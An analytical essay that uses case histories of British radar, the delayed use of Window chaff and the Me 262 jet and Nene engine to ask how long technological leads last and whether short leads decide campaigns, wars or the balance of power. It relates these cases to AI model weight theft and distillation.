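# Short-lived technological leads in history and whether they proved decisive

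## What counts as a short lead and what counts as decisive

Several of the best-known military inventions of the twentieth century belonged to one side for only a short time. Britain and Germany competed over radar and jet aircraft, and the United States alone had the atomic bomb for four years, before rivals copied these technologies, stole them or found ways to counter them. Historians and strategists still disagree about how much such head starts achieved. The general question is whether it can still matter who has a technology first when a state expects its rival to have it within months or a few years.

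How long a technological lead lasts matters to defence ministries because leads are expensive. In 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched the "third offset strategy", a plan to preserve the American technological edge with robotics, big data, directed energy and similar technologies. Basic estimates put the cost at $18 billion or more over the first five years. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis for the US Air Force's Air University, Brow (2017) took that cost as a reason to ask how long such an advantage can be expected to last.

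The question is sharper in artificial intelligence because a rival may be able to copy the finished product. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines as all the learnable parameters that a developer derives by training the model on massive datasets. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model without paying for the training. The saving is large, since models whose developers keep the weights private cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

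The theft lag is the time between a developer finishing a model and a rival stealing its weights. If a developer finishes a model in January and a rival steals the weights in March, the developer's lead with that model is about two months, even if the rival would have needed two years to build its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that a rival may always be able to catch up through theft, provided it has the skill to use and improve what it stole. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding attacks by the best-resourced states. The length of the theft lag is still a guess, because as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights from which to measure it.

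AI leads are short. According to *The Washington Post* (2026), British government researchers found in mid-2026 that a new Chinese model was about as good at hacking as American models from four to seven months earlier. The year before, they had found a lag of six to ten months.

### How a lead begins and ends

A lead is the time between one side having a working technology and its rival having an equivalent or an effective counter. The start date takes some judgement. A lead starts when a device does the military job its makers want from it, even if only one example exists. The German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a practical radar against a barge on the Rhine in 1904, as Brow recounts, but it would be a mistake to date a German lead in air-defence radar from then.

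Many leads end through diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states by any route, including independent invention. Two countries with the same published physics and similar industries can develop similar machines independently, as Britain and Germany did with the jet engine. A rival may also buy the technology from the holder or from a private firm. It may capture an example, and a crashed aircraft or an unexploded shell may be enough. It may also steal the technology by using spies, taking drawings or breaking into computer networks.

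A thief usually gets information, and turning it into a weapon takes time. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this step has become harder. Imperial Germany built a match for the *Dreadnought*, the British big-gun battleship, whereas a century later China was struggling to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard. In their account, weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money.

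Model weights would be an exception, since the stolen file is the product itself. The know-how behind a model looks more like a conventional secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scattered through code, documents and researchers' heads, which makes it harder to guard than weights. Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's, is a route somewhere between purchase and theft. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

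A lead can also end before the rival has an equivalent technology, if the rival finds a countermeasure. This is a device or tactic that makes a technology less useful without copying it, and it may be far cheaper than the technology it counters. The standard example is chaff, strips of metal foil that aircraft drop to confuse radar. Most countermeasures only weaken a technology, so the end date of a lead, like its start date, is often a range.

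A lead based on secret intelligence can end when the enemy discovers the source. Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from decrypted high-level enemy messages. If German commanders had realised that the Allies were reading their traffic, they could have changed their ciphers and procedures and cut off the source. The holder of such a lead has to ration its use, because every action based on the source risks revealing it.

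### The usable period

A single working prototype rarely affects a war. The holder needs enough of the new devices, and enough people who can operate them, and getting there uses up part of the lead. What remains is the usable period:

*usable period = the shorter of (rival's time to copy, rival's time to counter) − holder's time to field useful numbers*

All three times start at the holder's first working version. If the result is zero or less, the rival had caught up or found an answer before the holder was ready, so the lead had no usable period.

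Deployment can use up most of a technological lead. In an invented example, a navy tests a working radio-guided torpedo, then needs 30 months to manufacture the weapons and train the crews for a useful number of boats. A rival would need 48 months to build such a torpedo, but it learns of the project early through its agents, and 36 months after the test its ships carry a jammer that breaks the radio link. The lead therefore lasts 36 months, and the navy has the torpedo in useful numbers for only the last six.

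The result is very sensitive to fielding time. If the navy had equipped its boats in 24 months, a fifth less time than it took, the usable period would have doubled to a year. Taking six months longer than it did would have left no usable period.

The rival's time to counter may also depend on what the holder does. Other states learn from the first use, at the very least, that the technology is feasible, as Brow observes. Suppose the rival's agents had heard nothing, and its engineers needed six months from the first attack to build the jammer. If the navy sent out a handful of torpedoes in month 18, the jammer would arrive in month 24, six months before the main force was ready. If the navy waited until month 30, it would have six months to use the torpedoes before the jammer arrived. But it would have to keep a working weapon in store for a year, which would be hard to defend if the war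 were going badly.

Fielding a technology includes both producing it and integrating it into command, training, supply and tactics so that it serves a definite purpose. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but Germany gained no usable advantage because no fighters went up to intercept it. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) contrasts this episode with Britain's rapid construction of a complete air-defence system around its own radar sets.

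Technologies with many applications tend to take longest to adopt, because they require further inventions, reorganisation and new skills. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity and AI as military technologies, uses the transistor as an example. Computers and hearing aids incorporated semiconductors within a decade, but the telecommunications industry took much longer, although its needs had largely inspired the research. The political scientist Michael Horowitz built a theory around this kind of obstacle in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He uses the term "adoption capacity" for the money and organisational change that a state needs to take up a military innovation. These requirements delay both the state that holds the lead and the rival trying to copy it.

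An article in The Cipher Brief (2026), an American national-security publication, applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that a lead of a few months means almost nothing to armed forces that take years to bring a system into service. That seems right for anything that must go through military procurement, but less convincing for hacking, where someone with a better model might use it within days.

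The formula is biased towards caution because it treats the lead as over when a rival has its first working copy. The rival must still field its own version, so the holder can remain superior at the front after the lead ends. The number fielded on each side therefore matters as much as the dates.

### Three senses of "decisive"

A technology was decisive if an outcome would have been different without it. In *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory* (2002), the strategist Colin Gray separates decisive victory at the operational, strategic and political levels. Technological leads can be divided similarly, by whether they decided a campaign, a war or the lasting balance of power.

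A campaign is a connected series of operations with one aim, such as the air battle over Britain in 1940 or the submarine war in the Atlantic. A lead can decide a campaign even if its holder goes on to lose the war. To be decisive for the war, it must have changed who won, or at least the terms on which the fighting stopped. Many wartime inventions are credited only with shortening the war by some months. That is a weaker claim and needs different evidence, though those months may represent a great many lives. The lasting balance of power is the relative strength of states years afterwards. A lead might shift it without any fighting, if a rival gives way in negotiations or never dares to attack.

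Gray also warns against treating decisive victory as all or nothing, and adds the terms "strategic success" and "strategic advantage" for lesser results that may serve a government's purposes well enough. The caution applies to technology too. A device that made a campaign cheaper, or defeat less likely, was useful even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

The three senses also differ in how long a lead must last. A battle won during the usable period stays won after the rival catches up, so a few months can be enough to decide a campaign. To change the lasting balance, the holder has to use the lead to gain something that outlasts it, such as territory, a treaty, or self-reinforcing economic growth. In RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a set of simulations of competition over advanced AI, diffusion eroded the early lead under some assumptions, while under others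 feedback made even a modest lead compound.

A decisive strategic advantage goes far beyond these three senses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Bostrom's own wording, "complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post that accompanies the RAND study, also specifies the power to prevent others from catching up. In the historical examples Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014).

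People disagree about whether a gap of that size could be enough in AI. In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to Bostrom's argument that new technologies usually diffuse before a small group can dominate with them. Ten years later, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself very quickly (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). History offers no example that could settle the matter, because no state has ever dominated the whole world. Past cases are relevant to the three ordinary senses of "decisive" and to how quickly rivals respond.

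### What to ask of a case, and which cases survive

To compare leads, a reader needs to know how long each one lasted, how it ended, how many devices the holder fielded, against whom, and with what effect. The opponent is easy to overlook. Brow notes that an advantage over a terrorist group or a poor state is easier to gain and lasts longer than one over an equal, so a lead may look long because no capable rival tested it. The United States, for example, designed stealth aircraft to use against the Soviet Union but flew them mainly against much weaker opponents, such as Iraq in 1991.

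The evidence comes in several kinds. Case histories can trace a sequence of decisions closely, but they cannot show how a war would have gone without a new device. Wartime records of sightings and sinkings allow some measurement of a device's effect, and comparisons across many cases show whether a famous result was typical. Observers can follow leads opening and closing in the war in Ukraine as it happens, but only through incomplete reports. For the strategic effects of future AI, there are only models and analogies.

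Famous cases are also a biased sample. Brow chose stealth for study "primarily due to its longevity as an advantage", which makes it interesting but a poor basis for estimating how long advantages usually last. Historians create the same bias on a larger scale when they choose their subjects. Suppose that four of twenty short leads changed a campaign. If books cover those four and one spectacular failure, a reader will conclude that short leads succeed four times in five, when the true rate is one in five. Weapons that a rival countered before anyone had fielded them in numbers are especially likely to be overlooked.

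Testimony is biased in the same direction. The people who developed radar believed their work was decisive in the Allied victory, and they may have been right, but they couldn't know how the war would have gone without it. Secrecy has the opposite effect. An intelligence source that the enemy never discovers can go unmentioned in histories for decades, as Ultra largely did until the 1970s, so some successful leads are probably missing from the record too.

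## Early-warning radar and chaff: a case history

Early-warning radar gives a defender time to react to an air raid. A transmitter sends out short pulses of radio waves, aircraft reflect a little of each pulse, and a receiver picks up the echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo received after a thousandth of a second comes from an aircraft about 150 kilometres away. In 1940 the operator read that distance from the position of a blip along a line on a screen. Operators could judge the number of aircraft only very roughly, and sometimes mistook a flock of birds for a raid, according to RAF100 Schools' *The Battle of Britain and Radar*.

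### German sets and the British system

When war broke out in September 1939, Germany had more advanced radar than Britain. Britain relied on Chain Home, a line of fixed coastal towers that transmitted radio waves about 12 metres long across a wide area of sky. Germany's early-warning radar, Freya, was mobile and used a much shorter wavelength, which made it more accurate. A second German radar, Würzburg, used an even shorter wavelength and directed anti-aircraft guns.

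Chain Home was crude, but it had a longer range than Freya. Brow gives Freya a range of 40 to 75 kilometres, depending on the target's height. In *The Battle of Britain* (1946), his official despatch as head of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, Hugh Dowding put Chain Home's average range at about 80 miles (130 kilometres). The towers could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, so Britain added smaller stations, called Chain Home Low, to cover lower altitudes. By the summer of 1940 Britain had 20 large stations and 30 small ones, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System*. According to figures Brow cites, the two chains together had cost about £5 million by December 1940, half the price of a battleship.

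Brow attributes the difference to what each country wanted. The British remembered the bombing of London in the First World War and paid for radar to prevent a repeat. German planners were thinking about quick offensives and had little use for a defensive network.

Britain built what became known as the Dowding system around its radar towers. Radar station crews telephoned their reports to a Filter Room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff discarded surplus reports, turned the rest into tracks and decided which tracks were British. Dowding thought identifying the British tracks was the hardest and most important job in the room. Liaison officers knew where British bombers and patrols were flying, and during 1940 British aircraft began to carry a device that altered their radar echoes recognisably. Once a raid had crossed the coast, the Observer Corps followed it by eye and ear.

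The Filter Room sent each track at the same time to the control rooms of Fighter Command, its regional Groups and their smaller Sectors. Staff there plotted the raid with coloured counters on a map table, and removed each counter after 15 minutes so that nobody acted on a stale position. The Group commander decided which Sector should meet the raid, and with how many fighters. The Sector commander chose the squadrons and steered them by radio until the pilots could see the enemy. He also had to know where his own fighters were, so selected aircraft transmitted a signal for 15 seconds of every minute and ground stations took bearings on it.

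The squadrons could therefore wait on the ground. At 250 miles an hour, roughly the top speed of the main German bombers, a raid needed 19 minutes to cover 80 miles, and a squadron at "readiness" could take off in five. Without the warning, Dowding would have had to keep patrols in the air all day, wearing out pilots and engines, and some would have been landing to refuel just as the bombers arrived. The system also covered north-east England, which the Germans thought was lightly defended when they sent bombers there from Norway and Denmark on 15 August 1940. Battle of Britain 1940's *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations* recounts that Chain Home detected the formations far out and fighters met them near the coast.

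### What German intelligence missed

Britain kept the purpose of the towers secret, though the towers themselves could not be hidden. In 1939 General Wolfgang Martini, head of signals in the German air force (the Luftwaffe), sent an airship along the English coast to listen for radar. Accounts disagree about the date and the airship. An article published by the US Department of Defense says the LZ-127 left Frankfurt in May, whereas WW2 Today's *'Enemy Sighted'* names the Graf Zeppelin II and dates its mission to early in the year.

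The accounts also differ on why the airship's mission failed. According to WW2 Today, the crew listened on the wrong frequencies. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, the operators picked up Chain Home's signals but took them for interference, while the stations plotted the airship's course. Brow reports that Martini's staff had detected the 12-metre signals, but Martini could not believe anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. Each account implies that the Germans expected British radar to resemble their own.

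In mid-July 1940, as the main bombing campaign opened, the Luftwaffe's intelligence chief, Colonel Josef Schmid, issued a survey of British air strength that left out the radar network. German bombers attacked radar stations that summer, but Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, thought the raids ineffective and switched to bombing cities, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*.

British intelligence was hardly better. In 1939 a sympathetic German scientist sent the British a letter, the "Oslo Report", that described German work on radar. Brow recounts that the service ministries dismissed it as disinformation, and British scientists who believed it got a proper hearing only in 1941, after the British intercepted German radar signals.

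### How long the lead lasted

Brow estimates that the British advantage lasted about nine months in 1940, and calls it more strategic than technological. The nine-month figure is uncertain. Brow equates the period with the Battle of Britain, but Dowding dated the start of the battle to 10 July, and historians usually end it on 31 October, less than four months later.

How long the British lead lasted depends on what one counts as its end. If the lead was in the whole system, it had begun by the outbreak of war and lasted about two years, until Germany had something comparable. Once British bombers began to come in large numbers, Germany put its good radar sets to a new use. Under General Josef Kammhuber it built *Himmelbett*, a belt of night-fighter zones. In each zone one radar followed a bomber, another followed a German fighter, and a controller on the ground brought the two together.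 From 1942 the fighters had their own radar, Lichtenstein, for the last few kilometres, although Göring and many pilots had at first despised such aids, according to the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Some Aspects of German Airborne Radar Technology, 1942 to 1945* (2006). Germany also built a receiver, Klein Heidelberg, that tracked aircraft by the echoes of Chain Home's own transmissions, as Griffiths and Willis describe.

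A countermeasure came much sooner, in the autumn of 1940, when the Luftwaffe moved most of its bombing to night. Dowding admitted that his system was not accurate enough to bring a fighter within sight of a night bomber unless searchlights lit the bomber. In that sense the lead was usable only in the summer and early autumn of 1940, but Britain spent almost none of that time on deployment because most of the system was already working when the battle began. Night bombing could damage British cities but could not destroy Fighter Command, which the Germans needed to do before invading.

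### Did radar decide the Battle of Britain?

If early warning was decisive, the same pilots in the same aircraft would have lost without it. Dowding believed that no other source could have supplied the warnings and called them vital to the defence. But his despatch also gives a good deal of credit to other factors. By May 1940 he had lost the equivalent of 16 squadrons to the fighting in France, and 250 Hurricane fighters were lost in about ten days. He persuaded the War Cabinet to send no more, and considered that decision one of the great turning points of the war. He also wrote that Lord Beaverbrook's appointment as minister of aircraft production had a "magical" effect. After the appointment, he was shorter of trained pilots than of aircraft. An article summarised by the Royal Australian Air Force likewise ranks mass production alongside advanced technology, and argues that strategy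 and tactics are useless without both.

Geography also helped the British. England was out of range of German fighters until France fell, and even from French airfields the Messerschmitt 109 had only enough fuel to fight for a few minutes over London. A British pilot who bailed out over England might fly again within hours, while a German pilot was taken prisoner.

Historians differ on how close the battle was. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategic Misfortunes* argues that the Luftwaffe was never likely to win, and treats German mistakes as helpful to Britain but not essential. But a speaker in the RAF Museum's *The Battle* recalled writing a staff-college exercise and finding that, by the usual balance of forces, the Germans had to win. His superior told him to fudge it. If his calculation was right, something outside the usual count of forces made the difference. The control system is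 an obvious candidate, but German errors could also explain the outcome.

RUSI's *The Battle of Britain Debate* traces a line of writers since 1958 who doubt that fighter pilots alone stopped a German invasion. Stephen Roskill, the official naval historian, stressed Germany's lack of sea power. If Roskill was right, Germany might have won in the air and still not crossed the Channel.

Radar, as part of an integrated system, was probably decisive in the daylight air campaign, because Dowding had too few pilots for standing patrols. It could not have been enough without the aircraft and the Cabinet's decision to keep them in Britain. The claim that radar decided the war is much weaker, because it also requires that a German air victory would have led to invasion or surrender.

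### Chaff, ready and unused

By 1942 British bombers were flying into a German radar defence, and Britain had a cheap countermeasure, code-named Window, that it had not yet used. A metal strip about half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its waves strongly, so a bundle of falling strips looks like an aircraft on the screen. The Würzburg and Lichtenstein radars both used wavelengths of around 60 centimetres, so strips of about 30 centimetres would confuse gun-layers, ground controllers and night fighters at once. Northlincsweb's *The Introduction of Window* notes that the Germans had developed the same thing, which they called *Düppel*, and had not used it either. Each side held back because it feared the other would copy it.

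*The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, uses the minutes to trace the decision on Window, the British code name for chaff. The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it would affect radar in aircraft as well as on the ground, and the Chiefs withdrew permission for fear that German bombers might use it against British night fighters. By October an intelligence report stated with certainty that the Germans understood the principle. Henry Tizard, another leading government scientist, thought this settled the matter, but he missed the November meeting, at which Window was postponed again.

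In April 1943 a conference recommended using Window from 1 May, despite hearing that the strips in production were too few and the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed its use until after the invasion of Sicily. At the last meeting, on 15 July 1943, the minister responsible for civil defence still objected, but Churchill took personal responsibility for going ahead.

Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 the British lost 858 bombers and estimated that the Germans lost 27. Because chaff protected bombers, it was by then worth far more to the British, who were sending them out in hundreds.

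Arthur Harris, who led the British bomber force, later wrote that he had urged the use of Window for many months (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*). Webster and Frankland found that his deputy had not pressed for it at the November meeting, and they suggest that Harris may have preferred to wait for the 1943 campaigning season.

### Hamburg and the German recovery

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, and each dropped a bundle of strips every minute as it neared the city and on the way out. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly. The History Learning Site quotes a German controller telling a pilot, "Try without your ground control." Twelve bombers failed to return. These are the loss rates from Webster and Frankland, some worked out from their totals:

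| Night (1943) | Target | Bombers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Last six heavy raids before Window | Hamburg | 6.1% |
| 24 July | Hamburg | 1.5% |
| 27 July | Hamburg | 2.2% |
| 29 July | Hamburg | 3.5% |
| 2 August (violent storms) | Hamburg | 4.0% |
| 17 August (bright moonlight) | Peenemünde | 6.7% |
| 23 August | Berlin | 7.7% |
| 31 August | Berlin | 7.6% |
| 3 September (almost all Lancasters) | Berlin | 6.3% |

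The Germans began to adapt within three days. On 27 July their controllers stopped trying to guide fighters to single bombers and broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole stream. Two nights later the fighters made nearly a hundred interceptions. On 23 August the controllers named Berlin as the probable target more than an hour before the attack was due to begin, and night fighters shot down at least 33 of the 56 bombers lost.

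Many of these pilots used a method known as Wild Boar, waiting over the target and looking for bombers against the light of fires and searchlights. A radar operator quoted in the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* said that radar had nothing to do with his crew's success over Berlin. The recovery was fast partly because the method was not new. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War* relates that a former bomber pilot had been testing it during the spring and early summer, while Himmelbett was still the main defence.

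Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight than Hamburg, so the bottom of the table exaggerates the recovery. A fairer comparison is with raids on Berlin before Window. By the Canadian figures, two in March 1943 had loss rates of about 2.3% and 6.4%. Five to six weeks after Window was introduced, loss rates on Berlin raids were at least as high as in the spring, although Webster and Frankland think they would have been higher still without Window.

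German engineers also found a technical answer in a new night-fighter radar, Lichtenstein SN-2, introduced in the second half of 1943. Its wavelength of well over three metres was far too long for the existing strips to jam. British intelligence did not understand what it was until a German night fighter landed in England by mistake on 13 July 1944. The old name and the aerials both helped to conceal it. The aerials' length in a photograph suggested a familiar frequency band, but hidden coils tuned them to a lower one, as the Centre for German Communication and related Technology explains. Germany thus had a lead of its own for most of a year.

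Window gave the British one very destructive week. On the Canadian figures, Bomber Command killed about 45,000 civilians in July 1943, against 9,100 in June. It could return to Hamburg repeatedly at less than half its usual loss rate, and in that limited sense Window decided the battle over the city, though not the wider bombing campaign or the war. German arms production kept rising, and by the end of August the night fighters were again inflicting losses that Bomber Command could not sustain for long.

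### What the delay cost

Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, calculated that Window would have saved 230 bombers and their crews between April and mid-July 1943. At seven men to a heavy bomber, that is up to 1,600 airmen. The Chiefs of Staff put the figure at 286 bombers, a quarter of the front-line force. Each figure is about a third of British losses, which the two estimates counted differently. In March the Air Staff had estimated that Window would save 35% of the bombers that the Germans were shooting down. Webster and Frankland call the argument optimistic because it assumed that radar-guided fighters and guns would achieve nothing against Window.

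That was nearly true for a night or two, but the estimate holds only if the effect lasted fifteen weeks. From Hamburg to mid-November, the loss rate on major raids against Germany was 4.1%, about an eighth lower than the 4.7% in the preceding campaign against the Ruhr. The true effect was probably larger, because the later raids flew deeper into Germany and the defences had been improving. The share of bombers that came home damaged fell much further, from 11.5% to 6.6%, partly because Window made the radar-guided guns less accurate.

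Even the number of aircraft saved on the first night is uncertain. An official calculation on 26 July estimated that Window had saved 78 aircraft over Hamburg, but the loss rates it used imply about 36, because the force lost 12 bombers and would have lost 48 at a rate of 6.1%. The same method gives a saving of roughly 100 aircraft across all four Hamburg raids.

If Bomber Command had used Window earlier, the Germans would also have recovered from it earlier. At the beginning of 1943 Harris had about 500 bombers available on an average day, so Window would have protected a smaller force on the nights when it confused the defences most. Some of the 230 bombers would have been lost anyway, later in the year, to fighters that had already learned to manage without close radar control. The delay still probably led to the loss of well over a hundred crews, and the danger that had justified it was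 slight by 1943. The Germans had known about Window long before July, and Webster and Frankland found that they made little effective use of it against England.

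## Jet aircraft: a case history

In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor, then rushes out of the back. Propellers lose efficiency as an aircraft nears the speed of sound, so by the 1930s a few engineers in Britain and Germany could see that much faster aircraft would need another kind of engine. A German research aircraft made the first jet flight in August 1939, and a British one followed in May 1941.

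Germany was first to use a jet fighter on any scale, Britain had the best engines after the war, and in 1952 a British airline became the first to carry passengers by jet. None of these leads lasted more than a few years.

### The Me 262

The Messerschmitt 262 had two engines under its wings and four 30-millimetre cannon in its nose. Its prototypes regularly reached about 800 kilometres an hour in the spring of 1943. According to the aviation historian Alfred Price in *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, it was substantially faster than every Allied fighter in service, including Britain's jet, the Gloster Meteor.

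Germany completed about 1,400 Me 262s, but only some 300 reached combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Goering’s Big Bungle* (2008). Price found that the Luftwaffe had received more than 500 by early January 1945, but only about 60 were with operational units, and none of those was a day fighter. The number with front-line units peaked at about 180 on 9 April, a month before Germany surrendered.

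One reason was the engine, the Junkers Jumo 004. Turbine blades spin in very hot gas, and the alloys that withstand it need nickel and chromium, which the Allied blockade had made scarce. The German blades slowly stretched, and once they passed a set limit mechanics had to change the engine. Early engines rarely ran for more than ten hours. By June 1944 the figure was 25 hours, whereas the British Welland could run for 150 hours between overhauls, according to Russell's review of Hermione Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*.

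If each engine lasted 25 hours, a hundred Me 262s flying an hour a day would have needed 240 replacement engines a month. Junkers built about 300 a month in the third quarter of 1944, based on figures in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (Budrass, 2018). Mechanics could overhaul and reuse some engines, so the real demand for new ones was lower.

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Sharp (2022), in *10 myths you shouldn’t believe about the Messerschmitt 262*, argues that few of the aircraft lasted beyond 25 to 30 hours anyway, mostly because pilots crashed them. Budrass thinks units had plenty of spare engines. But Walther Hagenah, a former Me 262 pilot, told Price that spare parts and engines were short at the front because the transport system had broken down. Both accounts may be right if the factories built enough engines but the railways failed to deliver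 them.

Pilots were scarcer than aircraft. Hagenah's ground training on the jet lasted one afternoon, and some members of the unit had only about a hundred total flying hours. *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944* (Bradsher, 2014) reports that fuel cuts left the first full jet-fighter wing with barely enough for minimal training.

The first fighter unit, Kommando Nowotny, went into action in October 1944. In its first full month it claimed 19 Allied aircraft and lost six jets in combat, but accidents and technical failures destroyed seven more and damaged nine. By the end of the month, Bradsher writes, it had three serviceable aircraft left out of 30.

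### The Allied answer and the usable period

Allied pilots soon noticed that the jet was vulnerable near its own runway. Its engines gained power slowly, so a pilot who had slowed down to land could not speed up quickly enough to escape. Allied fighters began to patrol over the jet bases. On 7 October 1944 an American pilot, Urban Drew, was circling at 15,000 feet above the airfield at Achmer when two Me 262s began their take-off runs. Drew waited until they had left the ground, then dived and shot down both. The Germans had to post piston-engined fighters and anti-aircraft guns around the airfield to protect the jets during take-off and landing.

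These patrols required no new technology, only enough ordinary fighters to keep some over the airfields. They were working by October 1944. The Me 262 did not begin large attacks on bomber formations until 3 March 1945, when its pilots flew 26 sorties. Under the formula for the usable period, the lead had none, because Germany fielded useful numbers of jets about five months after the Allies had a counter. The formula is harsh here, since the patrols weakened the jets but did not stop them. Ignoring the patrols gives a usable period of about two months, ended by Germany's collapse.

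In those two months the jets fought well but in tiny numbers. Their best day was 31 March 1945, when they flew 58 sorties and shot down about 14 bombers and two fighters, losing four jets. Price puts the Allied losses at less than one per cent of the aircraft over Germany that day. On 10 April, 55 jets took off against more than 2,000 American bombers and escorts, and 27 were lost. Allied fighters caught many of these as they came in to land, short of fuel.

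The Me 262 did not decide any campaign. Like the V-2 missile, it entered service when Germany was already losing on every front. A few hundred more in service might have caused much heavier American bomber losses, which is why people have argued ever since about who was to blame for the delay.

### Hitler's bomber order

Hitler is popularly blamed for ruining the Me 262 by insisting that it carry bombs. Much of the evidence comes from German officers and industrialists whom the Americans questioned in 1945. Nearly all of them, including Göring, claimed that the order had appalled them. Hitler was dead by then, so they had good reason to shift the blame to him. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) complains that every senior figure its investigators interrogated was "buck passing".

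In May 1944 Hitler discovered that none of the finished Me 262s could carry bombs, and ordered that the aircraft be only a bomber. He wanted fast bombers to attack Allied troops as they landed in France, and Price thinks that fifty jets over Omaha Beach might well have made that landing fail. Bradsher believes the order set back Germany's air defence by six months, while Price puts the delay to the first fighter unit at less than three weeks.

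Too few engines were available for Hitler's order to have caused most of the six-month delay. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the Jumo 004 was not ready for line production until June 1944, and Messerschmitt began to receive it in volume only in October. Budrass counts 234 engines built in the second quarter of 1944, enough for 117 Me 262s with no spares. Germany therefore could not have had a large jet-fighter force that summer, whatever Hitler ordered.

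A shortage of engines is a weaker explanation from July onward. Junkers built 894 engines in the third quarter, enough for over 400 aircraft, although the Survey found that only about half of all the engines went to Messerschmitt. Price says more than a hundred finished fighter airframes were idle for lack of engines by September, but Sharp, citing contemporary records, says airframes waited for engines only briefly, around December.

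But three weeks looks too short. Sharp and Bradsher both say Hitler withdrew the order in November, not in September as Price says, and the production figures support them. Bradsher's figures show that 137 of the 208 Me 262s built in September and October were bombers, while none of those built in November and December were. Hitler also didn't allow the first full fighter wing until November, and its pilots then needed months of training. If engines were coming off the lines in reasonable numbers by August, as Price says, the order may have delayed that wing by about three months. Without that delay, the wing would have been ready around the end of November 1944, but it would have faced the same fuel shortage and the same Allied patrols over its airfields.

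Some historians blame earlier decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine blames Göring, saying he halted jet development in February 1940 because he expected the war to end soon, leaving about 35 engineers on the work. That is hard to reconcile with Budrass's staff records, which show 295 people in the Heinkel company's jet-engine subsidiary alone in April 1941. Sharp blames Willy Messerschmitt. In May 1943 the Luftwaffe's leaders decided to stop making his company's profitable Bf 109 fighter and build the jet instead, but Messerschmitt persuaded Hitler to overrule them. Junkers was short of airframes for testing its engines at the time, so more airframes might have made the engine ready a little sooner.

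### Britain sells the Nene

Germany built almost 6,500 jet engines during the war and Britain about 745. Giffard argues that the Germans made cheap engines for an emergency while British firms prepared for the post-war market. Budrass objects that Britain's good engines came mainly from the last year of the war. By 1946, Britain was well ahead. The Rolls-Royce Nene produced 5,000 pounds of thrust, about two and a half times as much as the Jumo 004.

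The Soviet Union was building its first jet fighters around captured German engines, which were weak and wore out quickly. In the spring of 1946 it asked to buy Rolls-Royce Nenes and smaller Derwents, along with the right to manufacture both engines. According to The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force*, Stalin had supposedly asked, "What fool will sell us his secrets?"

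The British government refused the manufacturing rights and for some months withheld an export licence for the engines too, but granted it in September 1946. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Britain was deep in debt and needed Soviet timber, and Moscow had hinted that a refusal would damage relations. The Air Ministry was confident that Rolls-Royce would stay several steps ahead of any customer, but the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years. A minister later told Parliament that the Nene was no longer on the secret list and that refusing a licence would have gone against general export policy (Hansard, 1948). Britain sold 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents in all.

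A competent engineer can learn an engine's shape and dimensions by examining it, but not how to make its alloys. A Soviet delegation toured British engine factories in December 1946 and reported on Nimonic-80, the heat-resistant alloy that helped British engines last so long. According to the aviation website article *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, Moscow secretly decided on 15 February 1947 to copy both engines. Soviet engineers took the Nene apart and reproduced it as the RD-45. They had trouble with the metals at first, but later developed a more powerful version, the VK-1.

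The copy went into a new swept-wing fighter, the MiG-15. According to A. R. W. Low, a junior British supply minister (Hansard, 1953), the Soviets had a prototype with a Nene by July 1948, and by October 1949 the fighter was in squadron service and an almost exact copy of the engine was in quantity production. The first engines had left Britain in December 1946, so copying the engine and fielding the fighter took at most 34 months, slightly less than the shortest time Bevin had feared.

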